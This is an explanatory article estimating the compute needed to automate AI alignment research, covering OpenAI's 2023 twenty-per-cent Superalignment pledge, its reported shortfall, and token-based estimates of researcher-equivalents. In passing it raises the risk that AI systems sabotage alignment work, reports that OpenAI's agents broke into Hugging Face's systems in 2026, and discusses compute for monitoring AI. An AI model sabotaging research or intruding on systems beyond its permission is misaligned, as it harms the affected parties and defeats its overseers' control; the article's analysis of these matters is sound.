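# How much compute would it take to automate AI alignment research?

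## What is being estimated, and in what units?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. Much of it is ordinary machine learning work. Researchers train models with deliberate faults to test whether their methods detect those faults, search a network's internals for signs of problems, or test whether one model can help a person judge another model's answers. Several AI laboratories and independent researchers now want AI systems to do a large part of this work. Because AI systems run on computing power, or compute, this plan raises the questions of how much compute the automated research would need and what share of a laboratory's supply should go to it.

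### Why the plan turns on compute

In 2023 the standard way to align a model was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) argued that people would not be able to do so for systems much smarter than themselves, and that nobody had a replacement for the method. OpenAI proposed building an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, meaning an AI system that proposes, runs and analyses alignment research with little human direction. It would then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up that system's work.

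The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the fullest version of the reasoning. First, if AI systems take over capabilities research (the work of making models more able) while safety still depends on human experts, who are slow and few, the humans will probably run out of time. Second, an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts should be no harder to build than a safe superintelligence. Anyone able to build the superintelligence directly could therefore build the researcher first and use its help to build the superintelligence, and the researcher may be possible to build even if the superintelligence is not.

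Carlsmith describes three ways that automating alignment research could fail. People may be unable to tell good alignment research from bad, particularly when it is conceptual and no experiment can settle the question. The AI systems may sabotage the work. Or a capable and honest automated researcher may exist, but its owners may give it too little time, staff, money or compute. An estimate of compute is relevant only to this last failure, and it rests on the large assumption that the research is worth having.

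Compute matters so much here because, once an AI system has been trained, adding research labour mostly means adding chips or running the same chips for longer. A human research group, by contrast, grows by hiring, and new experts take years to train. An AI system is trained once, and the chips that trained it can then run many copies at the same time. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a frontier model's training chips could run "millions" of copies.

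Ord points out that developers increasingly get better results by letting a model work longer on each problem, which uses more compute per copy. If each copy needs a hundred times as much compute, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies (or, nearly equivalently, each copy works a hundred times more slowly). A count of copies therefore means little unless it also specifies how much compute each copy uses.

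Chips that run automated alignment research can also run other work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's plan for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and notes that such a system could equally be a safety or alignment researcher. The same system could also work on making the next model more capable. The laboratory decides how to divide its compute between the two, which is why people ask laboratories to promise a percentage of it to safety.

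### Kinds of compute, and the units

Training compute goes into making a model. Inference compute goes into running it, whether to answer a customer or work through a research problem. Experiment compute is what a researcher, human or AI, uses for training runs and tests. An automated researcher needs both inference compute to think and experiment compute to test its ideas. R&D compute is the wider category of all compute a laboratory uses for research and model development, excluding what it uses to serve customers.

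Reinforcement learning compute is hard to classify as either training or inference. A model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever succeeded. The attempts are technically inference, but their purpose is training, and Ord calls them "inference-during-training". *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes audited public accounts of how AI companies use their chips, counts these attempts as internal inference, along with coding agents and evaluations. A company's total for internal inference would therefore include a lot of compute that isn't used to run automated researchers.

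Several units are in use, and none of them converts into the others without further assumptions.

- **FLOP**, or floating-point operations, count the individual calculations that a piece of work takes. FLOP/s, with "per second" added, is the speed of the hardware. A week on a small cluster and an hour on a huge one can come to the same number of FLOP, but only a laboratory that owns or rents the huge cluster can do the work in an hour. For this reason Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated both quantities for each of the 36 training innovations he catalogued.
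- **GPU-hours** count chips multiplied by time, a GPU being the kind of processor on which most AI work runs. A thousand chips busy for a day make 24,000 GPU-hours. Chips differ in power, so Dean and Larsen would convert them all into the equivalent of one model, such as Nvidia's H100, and publish the conversion rates.
- **Tokens** are the pieces of text, about three quarters of an English word each, that a language model reads and writes. They are a natural measure of how much thinking an AI researcher does and a poor measure of its experiments, which may use enormous compute and produce hardly any text.
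- **Dollars** usually mean list prices, the rates that outside customers pay for access to a model. In mid-August 2026 the median member of OpenAI's research organisation used more than $600 of inference a day at those prices. By October the median had reached $2,400, according to the November update of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. A list price is not what the computing costs the laboratory itself, and it can change while the chips stay the same.

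OpenAI also counts labour directly. In August its research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps. This doesn't mean that each person gained the equivalent of three extra researchers, because an agent-workday is eight hours of running time, regardless of what the agent produces. OpenAI's November update estimates that agents succeeded alone at only 35% of the research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Counting chips or running time doesn't directly measure the unit that matters for planning, the researcher-equivalent, which is the amount of AI work that yields as much research progress as one human researcher working for the same time.

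Thinking and experiments also compete for the same hardware. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. The trade was hypothetical, so the 30% figure deserves little weight, but the answers suggest that researchers see coding agents and compute as partly interchangeable.

### Pledges, estimates and measurements

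The best-known number in this debate is the 20% in OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge. Pledges, and proposals for them, concern how much compute a laboratory should set aside. The figure may come from a calculation, or it may be a round number large enough to show that the company is serious. OpenAI's announcement does not derive the 20% from the amount of work to be done.

A bottom-up estimate starts from the work instead. Someone picks a number of researcher-equivalents, works out what each would use, and adds it all up. In its simplest form:

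*compute needed = N × (i × (1 + m) + e)*

Here *N* is the number of researcher-equivalents, *i* is the inference compute each one uses over the period, *e* is the experiment compute each one uses, and *m* is the extra compute spent monitoring the AI systems, as a fraction of inference compute. The result is an amount of compute, which can be converted to a share by dividing it by a particular laboratory's total. The harder thinking Ord describes increases *i* but not *e*. An estimate that omits *e* may be far too low, and any error in a guessed *N* carries over into the estimate.

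The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic demonstration in which nine agents spent a combined 800 hours on a safety research problem and used about $18,000 of compute, or about $22.50 per agent-hour. Converting this to a cost per researcher-equivalent would require judging how much human research time an agent-hour is worth.

The third kind of figure is a measured share, which records how a laboratory used its chips over some period. The main example is Anthropic's 6% for safety, from one week in July 2026. A measured share can show whether a laboratory keeps a pledge, if both refer to the same total, but it cannot show that the amount was enough. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caveat that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing, so a share of compute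 is an imperfect guide to effort.

### Twenty per cent of what?

Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute and uses 45 to serve customers and 55 for R&D. A promise to give alignment research "20% of compute" could mean 20% of the total, which is 20 units, or 20% of R&D compute, which is 11. If the compute needed per researcher-equivalent is held fixed in the formula above, the first promise supports nearly twice as many automated researchers as the second.

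All the numbers below are invented. Other totals are possible. Suppose also that the laboratory had 50 units when it made the promise and has doubled that number since, and that research by AI agents accounts for 10 of its 55 R&D units.

| What the 20% refers to | Size of that total | Units owed |
|---|---|---|
| All compute today | 100 | 20 |
| R&D compute today | 55 | 11 |
| All compute on the day of the promise | 50 | 10 |
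| Research carried out by AI agents | 10 | 2 |

The conversion matters in the other direction too. A promise of 20 units is only 20% of the whole laboratory's total but 36% of its R&D total.

Press reports have mixed up such totals. OpenAI said in 2023 that it would spend 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" over the following four years. The South China Morning Post reported this as 20% of the compute the company "has secured over the next four years", which readers could easily take to include chips OpenAI had yet to buy. For a fast-growing company, the two readings give very different amounts of compute.

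News reports also differ on what Anthropic's percentages are shares of. Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives about 6% of the compute used for AI research and 12% of the compute used for research that AI itself carries out. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives 6 to 12% of the company's "computing resources", depending on the type of research, which sounds like a share of all its compute. In the invented laboratory, 6% of R&D compute is 3.3 units, while 6% of all compute is 6 units. The higher percentage can even be the smaller amount, since 12% of the 10 units that go to AI-run research is 1.2 units.

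A company's total compute can mean the compute it uses or the compute it owns. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, distinguishes the two in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) because some developers rent most of their compute. No laboratory's total is close to the world's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. A fifth of that would have been 2 to 3% of the world supply.

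### Research, monitoring and safety testing

Even once the total is settled, the safety share depends on which activities it includes. Ghaffary's report calls Anthropic's 6 to 12% "safety monitoring", while Soni's calls it "safety work", and these are different activities. Alignment research tries to find methods that make systems trustworthy. Monitoring watches systems that are already running, and the compute it needs rises with the amount of activity to watch, whether or not anyone learns anything new. The Ukrainian outlet Irtafax, in *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, reports that OpenAI puts monitoring at about 20% of the inference compute being monitored. That figure is unrelated to the 20% from 2023. If the invented laboratory ran 25 units of monitored inference, the monitors would use 5 more, and counting those 5 as alignment compute would increase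 the alignment budget without adding any experiments.

Safety testing is different again, because it checks whether a particular model or safeguard is fit for use. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI tightened its controls. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the chips it allocated to reinforcement learning runs on its strongest class of models went to runs that tested the new safety and security measures. These runs used a lot of compute for safety, but possibly very little of it for alignment research.

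The share of a company's compute that goes to safety depends on what counts as safety and which total it is divided by. In Dean and Larsen's example of a public disclosure, an imaginary company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities R&D, 4% for R&D with minimal effect on capabilities, and 4% for classifiers that check for misuse. The rest serves customers or stands idle. The safety share could be 4% of all compute if only the non-capabilities R&D counts, or 8% if the classifiers count too. The non-capabilities R&D is also about 6% of R&D compute. Even the 4% is an upper limit for alignment, because research that does little for capabilities may be about something else.

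Much work helps with both safety and capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful cases as capabilities, because they want a rule for slowing AI progress and a company under such a rule has an incentive to relabel its work as safety. In its July measurement, Anthropic similarly counted compute as capability work when it served both aims equally. This convention is sensible for keeping companies from overstating their safety work, but it gives a lower safety share than counting all the compute that helps with alignment.

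## What did OpenAI promise in 2023, and what became of it?

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to build the automated alignment researcher and then scale up its work.

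Building the researcher meant training it and then testing OpenAI's methods on deliberately misaligned models, so the 20% had to cover several years of experiments as well as running the finished system.

### The idea in 2022

Leike had described the plan more than a year earlier, in a March 2022 post proposing an "MVP" for alignment. In start-ups, an MVP, or minimum viable product, is the simplest version that does the job. Leike's MVP was an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. Carlsmith takes the term from him in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*

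The idea soon became company policy. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) describes OpenAI's earlier approach as a combination of human feedback, AI systems that help people evaluate other AI systems, and AI systems that do alignment research. Leike defended the same combination in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022).

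Leike and OpenAI both published doubts about the plan at the time. In *An MVP for alignment*, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum critique *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, Leike worried that a system very like the alignment MVP might speed up AI progress more than it speeds up alignment, since the two kinds of research consist largely of the same tasks. In an August 2022 account of its approach, quoted by the blogger dmm (2022), OpenAI conceded that even the least capable models able to help with alignment might already be too dangerous to use if they weren't properly aligned.

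By 2023 Leike had an answer to the first worry. He said far more people were working on capabilities than on alignment, so if automation took over the same tasks for both groups, the smaller group would gain more. This seems right as long as the benefit comes from saving people's time, but it is much less convincing once AI systems do most of the work and chips matter more than headcount. In that case, the plan needed a share of compute for alignment research as well as a capable AI system.

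### Why 20%?

That July, in the podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Daniel Filan asked Leike why OpenAI had chosen 20% and not 5% or 80%. Leike replied that the company wanted a number large enough to show it was serious. He thought it was the largest single investment in alignment anyone had made, and plausibly larger than all the others combined. OpenAI also had reason not to promise much more, since it still wanted to train frontier models, which takes a lot of compute, and people might not have believed a much bigger promise.

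The 20% looked both impressive and manageable as a budget, but neither consideration has anything to do with how much compute the research needs. Leike said "we don't really know" how much that is. He said the team might need much less than the 20%, or a lot more, in which case it would have to go back and ask. He was fairly optimistic that it could get more if it found a good way to use it. OpenAI has never published a calculation behind the figure, and Leike's account suggests that it never made one.

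He was more specific about what the compute would buy. He described the team's strategy as an attempt to "turn compute into alignment", and gave Filan several examples:

- **Better oversight.** A critique model reads another model's answer and points out flaws, which makes a human judge's job easier. The team could spend more compute here by, for instance, generating many critiques and keeping the best.
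- **Automated interpretability.** OpenAI had already shown GPT-4 records of what made individual neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model, become active, and had it write an explanation for each neuron. The explanations were mostly poor, Leike said, but the method could cover every neuron in the network, and other models could score the results.
- **The automated researcher.** Once it existed, the team could simply run more of it.

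Leike was also willing to use compute less efficiently for safety. He wanted to give AI systems small, self-contained tasks that people could check, and then piece the results together. Training a system end to end on the final outcome might produce a more capable researcher, but one that is harder to trust. A commercial chatbot that gave up capability this way would lose customers. An internal research system only has to be useful to its owner, so Leike thought OpenAI could accept the inefficiency. A trustworthy automated researcher could therefore need more compute per result than the most capable one available.

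The team had about 20 people, and Leike doubted that it would grow past a hundred within the four years. The rest of the growth would come from "millions of virtual people". If AI progress became very fast, he hoped that automated researchers could do thousands of years' worth of work every week. A thousand years of work a week is the output of about 52,000 people working full time. He didn't say how many chips the automated researchers would need.

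Leike wanted to know within two years which techniques would make an automated researcher trustworthy, and to have mostly finished building it within three, by the middle of 2026. The team had tried to use GPT-4 for alignment research and found it "not very useful" because the model wasn't smart enough. So in 2023 OpenAI had no automated researcher to run, and much of the compute would have been needed only towards the end of the four years.

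### A fixed stock and a running share

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had "secured to date". Leike told Filan that this meant everything OpenAI could use at that moment plus everything it had placed purchase orders for. Filan also asked whether the company would keep to roughly the same proportion as it acquired more, and Leike said that it depended on how things went. The promise therefore covered a fixed amount of compute rather than 20% of whatever the company had at any given time.

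Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute when it promises 20% of them, and its compute triples every year. Three years later it has 2,700 units. The promised amount is still 20 units, or about 0.7% of the total, whereas 20% of the lab's current compute would be 540 units.

OpenAI's computing power actually grew a little faster than this. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates OpenAI's total in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same computing power. The estimates are based on the electrical capacity of the data centres OpenAI rents, which the company disclosed as 0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025, and on assumptions about which chips it was using.

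The table uses the fleet at the end of 2023 as a stand-in for the compute secured in July of that year. The first two columns are Epoch AI's estimates, and the other two are calculated from them.

| End of year | Estimated fleet (H100-equivalents) | 20% of the 2023 fleet, as a share of this fleet | A running 20% (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100,000 | 20% | 20,000 |
| 2024 | 400,000 | 5% | 80,000 |
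| 2025 | 1,700,000 | 1.2% | 340,000 |

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's computing power may roughly quadruple again in 2026. If it does, the fixed 20,000 will be about 0.3% of the fleet by the end of the year.

This share is 1.2% when measured in chips, but a fifth of the 2023 electrical capacity is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the capacity at the end of 2025. The two figures differ because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity, so total computing power has grown faster than electrical capacity.

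The stand-in for July 2023 could be too high or too low. OpenAI was growing quickly, so it presumably had fewer chips running in July than in December. But Leike's definition also included chips on order, some of which may have been for delivery in 2024 or later. If we generously assume that everything OpenAI had running at the end of 2024 was already on order in July 2023, the pledge would come to 80,000 H100-equivalents. That is four times the earlier estimate, but still less than 5% of the fleet at the end of 2025.

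### What was the pledge worth?

The value of the pledge also depends on how long the chips run. The announcement doesn't make clear whether the team would have 20% of the chips for all four years or an amount spread over those years. Fortune's AI editor, Kahn (2024), reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that this was still unclear inside the company ten months later. One of his sources said nobody had ever told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or perhaps 1% or 2% in each of the first three and the bulk in the fourth.

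These readings differ by a factor of four in total compute. The table below gives the total under each reading for a stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents. A chip-year is one chip running for one year.

| Reading of the pledge | Chips in use | Total over four years | Rough value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in every year | 20,000 throughout | 80,000 chip-years | $1.2 billion |
| 5% in every year | 5,000 throughout | 20,000 chip-years | $300 million |
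| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1,000, then 17,000 | 20,000 chip-years | $300 million |

The dollar values are estimates made for this table. Epoch AI cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents that year. Dividing the spending by the simple average of 1.05 million gives about $15,000 per chip-year, or $1.75 an hour. Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so the same computing cost more in 2023 and should cost less by 2027. A price from 2025, the middle of the period, seems a fair compromise. In the generous case of a 400,000-chip stock, the totals quadruple to between roughly $1.2 billion and $5 billion.

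Twenty thousand chips would have been a lot for a team of about 25 people, at 800 chips each. For OpenAI as a whole, it soon stopped being a large commitment. Spread over four years, the $1.2 billion reading comes to $300 million a year, about 2% of the 2025 cloud bill. A running share of 20% would have been worth $3.2 billion in 2025 alone, more than twice that four-year total.

### Refused requests and the end of the team

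About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that its allocation never came close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. OpenAI had pledged a share of that fixed amount, not of its total compute as it grew.

By their account, OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and the team received its allocation through this ordinary process. Between budget meetings, researchers could also request "flex" compute, extra chips for new projects. According to the same account, senior managers routinely rejected the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team of the rejections, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment.

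In December 2023 the team published experiments on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. But one source told Kahn that the shortage of compute had held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

Five of the sources said the team's compute shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a member of OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never resumed work at the company. The sources said Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. Another source disagreed about the timing and said the shortage had existed from the start. In either case, the public pledge didn't guarantee the team any particular number of chips.

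Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 members to other groups. Holmes reported in The Information, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, that according to the company this brought them into the broader research organisation. There is a reasonable case for the change, since alignment methods are of little use if the people who train the models don't adopt them. But it also removed the only group whose compute allocation anyone could have compared with OpenAI's promise.

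Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike. They thanked him, said that safety work had to keep pace with each new model, and stressed rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". The passages Kahn quotes don't mention the 20%. Kahn describes their position as a shift from theoretical work on making future models safe, which had been the Superalignment team's purpose, to testing models under development.

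The sources who said OpenAI broke its promise were anonymous, and some may have had grievances against the company. They also had reasons to stay quiet, since some feared for their jobs and OpenAI had required departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose their equity for criticizing it. Their accounts agree on the main point, and Leike supported part of it under his own name. It seems safe to conclude that the team asked for compute, often didn't get it, and had far less than 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

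It is less clear whether this broke the pledge as written. Under one of the readings in the table, a team with 5% of the stock in its first year would have been exactly on schedule to reach 20%. Leike had said that GPT-4 was too weak to automate the research and that his team was still working out how to use the compute well, so a slow start was to be expected. The refusals are harder to reconcile with the promise. In 2023 he had expected that a team with a good use for more compute could get it. Less than a year later, managers were rejecting his team's requests when it still had far less compute than OpenAI had already promised.

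### OpenAI's answer to the Senate

On 22 July 2024 five U.S. senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. They first asked whether the company planned to honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to AI safety research. They also asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it did not plan to, what percentage it was dedicating instead.

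The senators' question was a poor way to get a number. It left out the words "secured to date", so it asked about something closer to a running share, which OpenAI had never promised. It also asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could avoid giving one by saying yes.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied on 31 July that the company would keep its promise. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), he wrote that the 20% was for "safety-related research over multiple years". He also wrote that the commitment covered compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that the company had always intended it for safety efforts across its teams, not for one team alone.

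The announcement partly supports Kwon. In it, OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but also said it expected "many teams to contribute", so a shortfall in one team's budget doesn't prove a shortfall across the company. However, the 2023 promise was for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", which is much narrower than safety-related research. OpenAI said the new team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make models like ChatGPT safer.

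This difference could involve a lot of compute. Leike told Filan that after ChatGPT became popular, the work of aligning OpenAI's current models had moved out of the alignment team and into many others, and that it probably occupied more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds. Much of that work also makes the product better, so OpenAI would do it even without a pledge. If it counts towards the 20%, the company could keep its promise without giving any additional compute to the problem it announced in 2023.

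### Could OpenAI still keep the promise?

The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI still has time to keep its promise if the promise allows most of the compute to come in the final year. Doing so would take little of its compute. The whole fleet that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could supply the 20,000 chip-years in the lower readings in about four days, and the 80,000 in the highest reading in about seventeen. On a broad definition of safety, the chips that OpenAI moved to testing its safeguards in the summer of 2026 might also count.

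Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI kept its promise. They would need to know how much compute it had secured as of 5 July 2023, the schedule for spending it, which work qualified, and how many chip-hours were used. OpenAI later disclosed its electrical capacity, which gives a rough idea of the compute it had secured, but it has published no usage record for the Superalignment team or for safety work as a whole. The public knows about the team's share only from people who spoke to a reporter, and they said only that it was far below 20%.

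Even an auditor with full access to OpenAI's logs would have had to choose between readings of the pledge that differ fourfold in total compute, because there was no agreed schedule or definition of eligible work. If the pledge had fixed these terms in advance, the team would have had a definite amount to claim each quarter, and a refusal would have been easy to recognise as a breach.

The episode also provides little evidence about how much compute automated alignment research needs. The team never received the promised amount, and the models available during its ten months were too weak to serve as automated researchers, so nobody found out whether 20,000 chips would have been too few or far more than the team could use.

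## How many AI researchers can a given amount of compute run?

Whether 20,000 chips is a large or a small budget for alignment research depends on how much research they could do. The usual way to find out is to count tokens. Estimate how many tokens a second the chips can produce, estimate how many tokens match a second of a human researcher's work, and divide:

*researcher-equivalents = (T × s) ÷ k*

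A laboratory can run *sT/k* researcher-equivalents on alignment, where *T* is the number of tokens its chips can produce per second, *s* is the share of those tokens that goes to alignment research, and *k* is the number of tokens that match one second of a human researcher's work. If the chips produce 1 million tokens per second, 20% of them go to alignment research, and *k* is 100, the laboratory can run 2,000 researcher-equivalents.

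A laboratory chooses the share *s*, so *s* is uncertain only in that the laboratory might change its mind. *T* is an engineering quantity, but it can vary more than tenfold with model size and the length of the documents the model works on. Nobody has measured *k* for alignment research, and the values people have used or implied range from about 8 to about 40,000.

The formula compares a second of AI running time with a second of human work, so it counts researchers who work around the clock. A person works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so 2,000 researcher-equivalents running continuously would do as much in a year as 8,760 employees. The figures below leave out this factor unless otherwise noted.

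The formula also counts only the compute used to run the AI researchers, not the compute for experiments or monitoring. If monitoring adds 20% to inference compute, as OpenAI reports, the same chips can run about a sixth fewer researchers.

### Finnveden's 2023 model

Lukas Finnveden applied this conversion to alignment research in 2023, when he worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He asked how many copies of a very large model could run on the chips that had trained it.

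Finnveden put the world's stock of AI chips in early 2023 at about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. He imagined a developer using a quarter of it for a year, which gives about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP for training. To work out what model this would produce, he made three assumptions:

- Processing one token takes about 4 FLOP per parameter. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a larger model has more of them. The theoretical figure is 2, but he assumed that chips reach only half their rated speed.
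- Training on a token takes three times as much compute as running the model on it, because training also has to work out how to adjust each parameter.
- The developer trains on 20 tokens per parameter. This is the ratio from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which looked for the best way to divide compute between a larger model and more data.

Training a model with *p* parameters therefore takes 3 × 4 × 20 × *p*² = 240*p*² FLOP. Setting this equal to 3 × 10²⁸ gives a model of about 11 trillion parameters. Each token then takes about 4.5 × 10¹³ FLOP to produce, so the training chips can produce around 22 million tokens a second, which Finnveden rounded to 20 million.

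He then assumed that 100 tokens would match one second of a human researcher's work. At that rate, 20 million tokens a second is equivalent to 200,000 researchers. If a fifth of the chips were used for alignment, that would be equivalent to 40,000 alignment researchers, compared with about 25 people on OpenAI's Superalignment team.

The model assumes a quarter of the world's 2023 chips, equivalent to about a million H100s at their rated speed. No company had that much hardware in 2023, but OpenAI had an estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The model's weakest assumption is the 100 tokens, a number that Finnveden said he had "more-or-less made up".

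### Why costlier training means more copies

If developers follow the Chinchilla ratio, the owner of a model that took more compute to train can run more copies of it, as Finnveden's companion post explains.

Suppose a developer doubles a model's number of parameters. The model needs twice as much training data, and each token of that data takes twice as much compute, so training takes four times as much compute. Running the model takes only twice as much per token. To finish training in the same time, the developer needs four times as many chips. After training, those chips can generate twice as many tokens per second as the original chips could with the smaller model. The number of copies that the training chips can run therefore grows with the square root of training compute.

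Training a model is something like running a huge number of copies of it at once. Training Finnveden's 11-trillion-parameter model in a year would mean processing about 220 trillion tokens, or 7 million a second. Since training takes three times as much compute per token as running the model, the same chips can run the finished model at about 22 million tokens a second.

A shorter training run also requires more chips for the same compute, and those chips can run more copies of the model afterwards. Finnveden considered a model trained with a thousand times as much compute, in four months instead of twelve. The extra compute multiplies the number of copies by about 32 and the shorter run triples that, for roughly a hundred times as many in total.

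At twenty million tokens a second, AI systems could match all human AI researchers even if each token were worth far less than a second of human work. If the world had 10,000 such researchers, for instance, the AI systems would match them at a *k* of 2,000. Finnveden therefore expected the first highly productive AI research to come from large numbers of mediocre or specialised systems, or from systems that think for a very long time. He thought this would help with safety, because people could follow each small step even if they couldn't have produced the whole result.

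### What a few months' lead would buy

Finnveden modeled what a cautious group of developers could do with a lead over its competitors. The group keeps advancing until going further would create a serious risk of AI takeover. It then stops all capabilities research and puts all its effort into alignment (*s* = 100%) until the others catch up.

The speed of each copy matters as well as the total number of tokens. Finnveden assumed that a copy would produce about 50 tokens a second, and that the 100 tokens needed for a second of research could come from ten copies producing ten tokens each. Ten copies together would produce 500 tokens a second, enough for five seconds of research. They would also work 24 hours a day instead of eight, so each group of ten would do 15 months of one researcher's work in a month.

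Twenty million tokens a second is enough for 40,000 such groups. Finnveden's result was only 15,000 researchers, each doing 15 months of work per month of lead. He seems to have included the longer working day when calculating the speed but forgotten it when calculating the total. With that corrected, a three-month lead provides 45 months of work from each of 40,000 researchers, or 150,000 person-years. An organization that used a fifth of its chips for alignment would get 30,000 person-years.

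If research couldn't be split between copies, the total amount of work would be the same, but individual projects would take longer. A copy producing 50 tokens a second would work at half human speed, or 1.5 times human speed if we include the work it does overnight. The group would have 400,000 slow researchers instead of 40,000 fast ones, and none of them could do more than four and a half months of work in three months. A project that needs years of consecutive steps would not be finished in that time, however many copies were available.

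Finnveden's guess of 50 tokens a second has held up well for ordinary commercial service. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) gave speeds of about 30 to 60 tokens a second for several leading models. His other assumptions are shakier. If people have to check the work, their number and speed may limit progress long before the chips do. If a competitor steals the model, the lead disappears at once. The group may also be unable to afford a pause in which it earns little from an expensive model.

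### How many tokens can today's chips produce?

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates *T* for OpenAI. Epoch AI used press reports from 2025 to estimate that OpenAI ran its models on the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s. It guessed that GPT-5 used between 50 billion and 300 billion parameters for each token, which implies roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate, based on the number of ChatGPT messages and their probable length, gave about 20 trillion. Combining the two gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day, or 220 million a second.

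This is eleven times Finnveden's 20 million, from about half as many chips. The main reason is that GPT-5, if Epoch AI's guess is right, is far smaller than an 11-trillion-parameter model. Developers trained models to reason at length before answering instead of only making them bigger, so each token took less compute but a hard task needed many more tokens.

Epoch AI's numbers give a rough answer to the question about OpenAI's 2023 pledge. They imply that GPT-5 produces about 460 tokens a second on each H100-equivalent, so 20,000 of these chips would produce about 9 million tokens a second. If a researcher thinks at 100 tokens a second, that equals the thinking of about 90,000 researchers, but only on tasks GPT-5 can do.

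The number of AI researchers that a given amount of compute can run also depends heavily on the length of their inputs. A model first reads its input and stores intermediate results. It then writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to fetch the model's parameters and the stored results from memory. Serving many requests together is more efficient because the chips can fetch the parameters once for all of them. But each request has its own stored results, which grow with the length of the input. Longer inputs therefore leave room for fewer requests at a time, and they also take more computation to read.

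Epoch AI modelled this for 3.4 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It assumed they were all running Kimi K2.6, an open model about as capable as GPT-5, and adjusted the results to fit tests on real hardware. The last two columns below are calculated from Epoch AI's totals, with *k* set to 100.

| Input and output tokens per request | Output tokens per second, all chips | Output tokens per second, per chip | Researcher-equivalents per 1,000 chips |
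|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 5,900 | 59,000 |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 1,800 | 18,000 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 150 | 1,500 |

The number of researchers falls by a factor of 40 from the first row to the last, with no change in the chips or the model. The lower rows seem more realistic because a research agent has to keep track of code, papers and earlier results. Epoch AI puts the average input for agents that write code at about 25,000 tokens and notes that long sessions can reach several hundred thousand.

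### How many tokens match a second of research?

Epoch AI estimated *k* in two ways when it converted OpenAI's tokens into workers. The first assumed that a token from GPT-5 is worth the same as a token of human thought. People think at about 380 words a minute, or about 8 tokens a second. The second used tasks set by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, which is between 28 and 280 tokens for each second of human work. Finnveden's invented figure of 100 is within that range.

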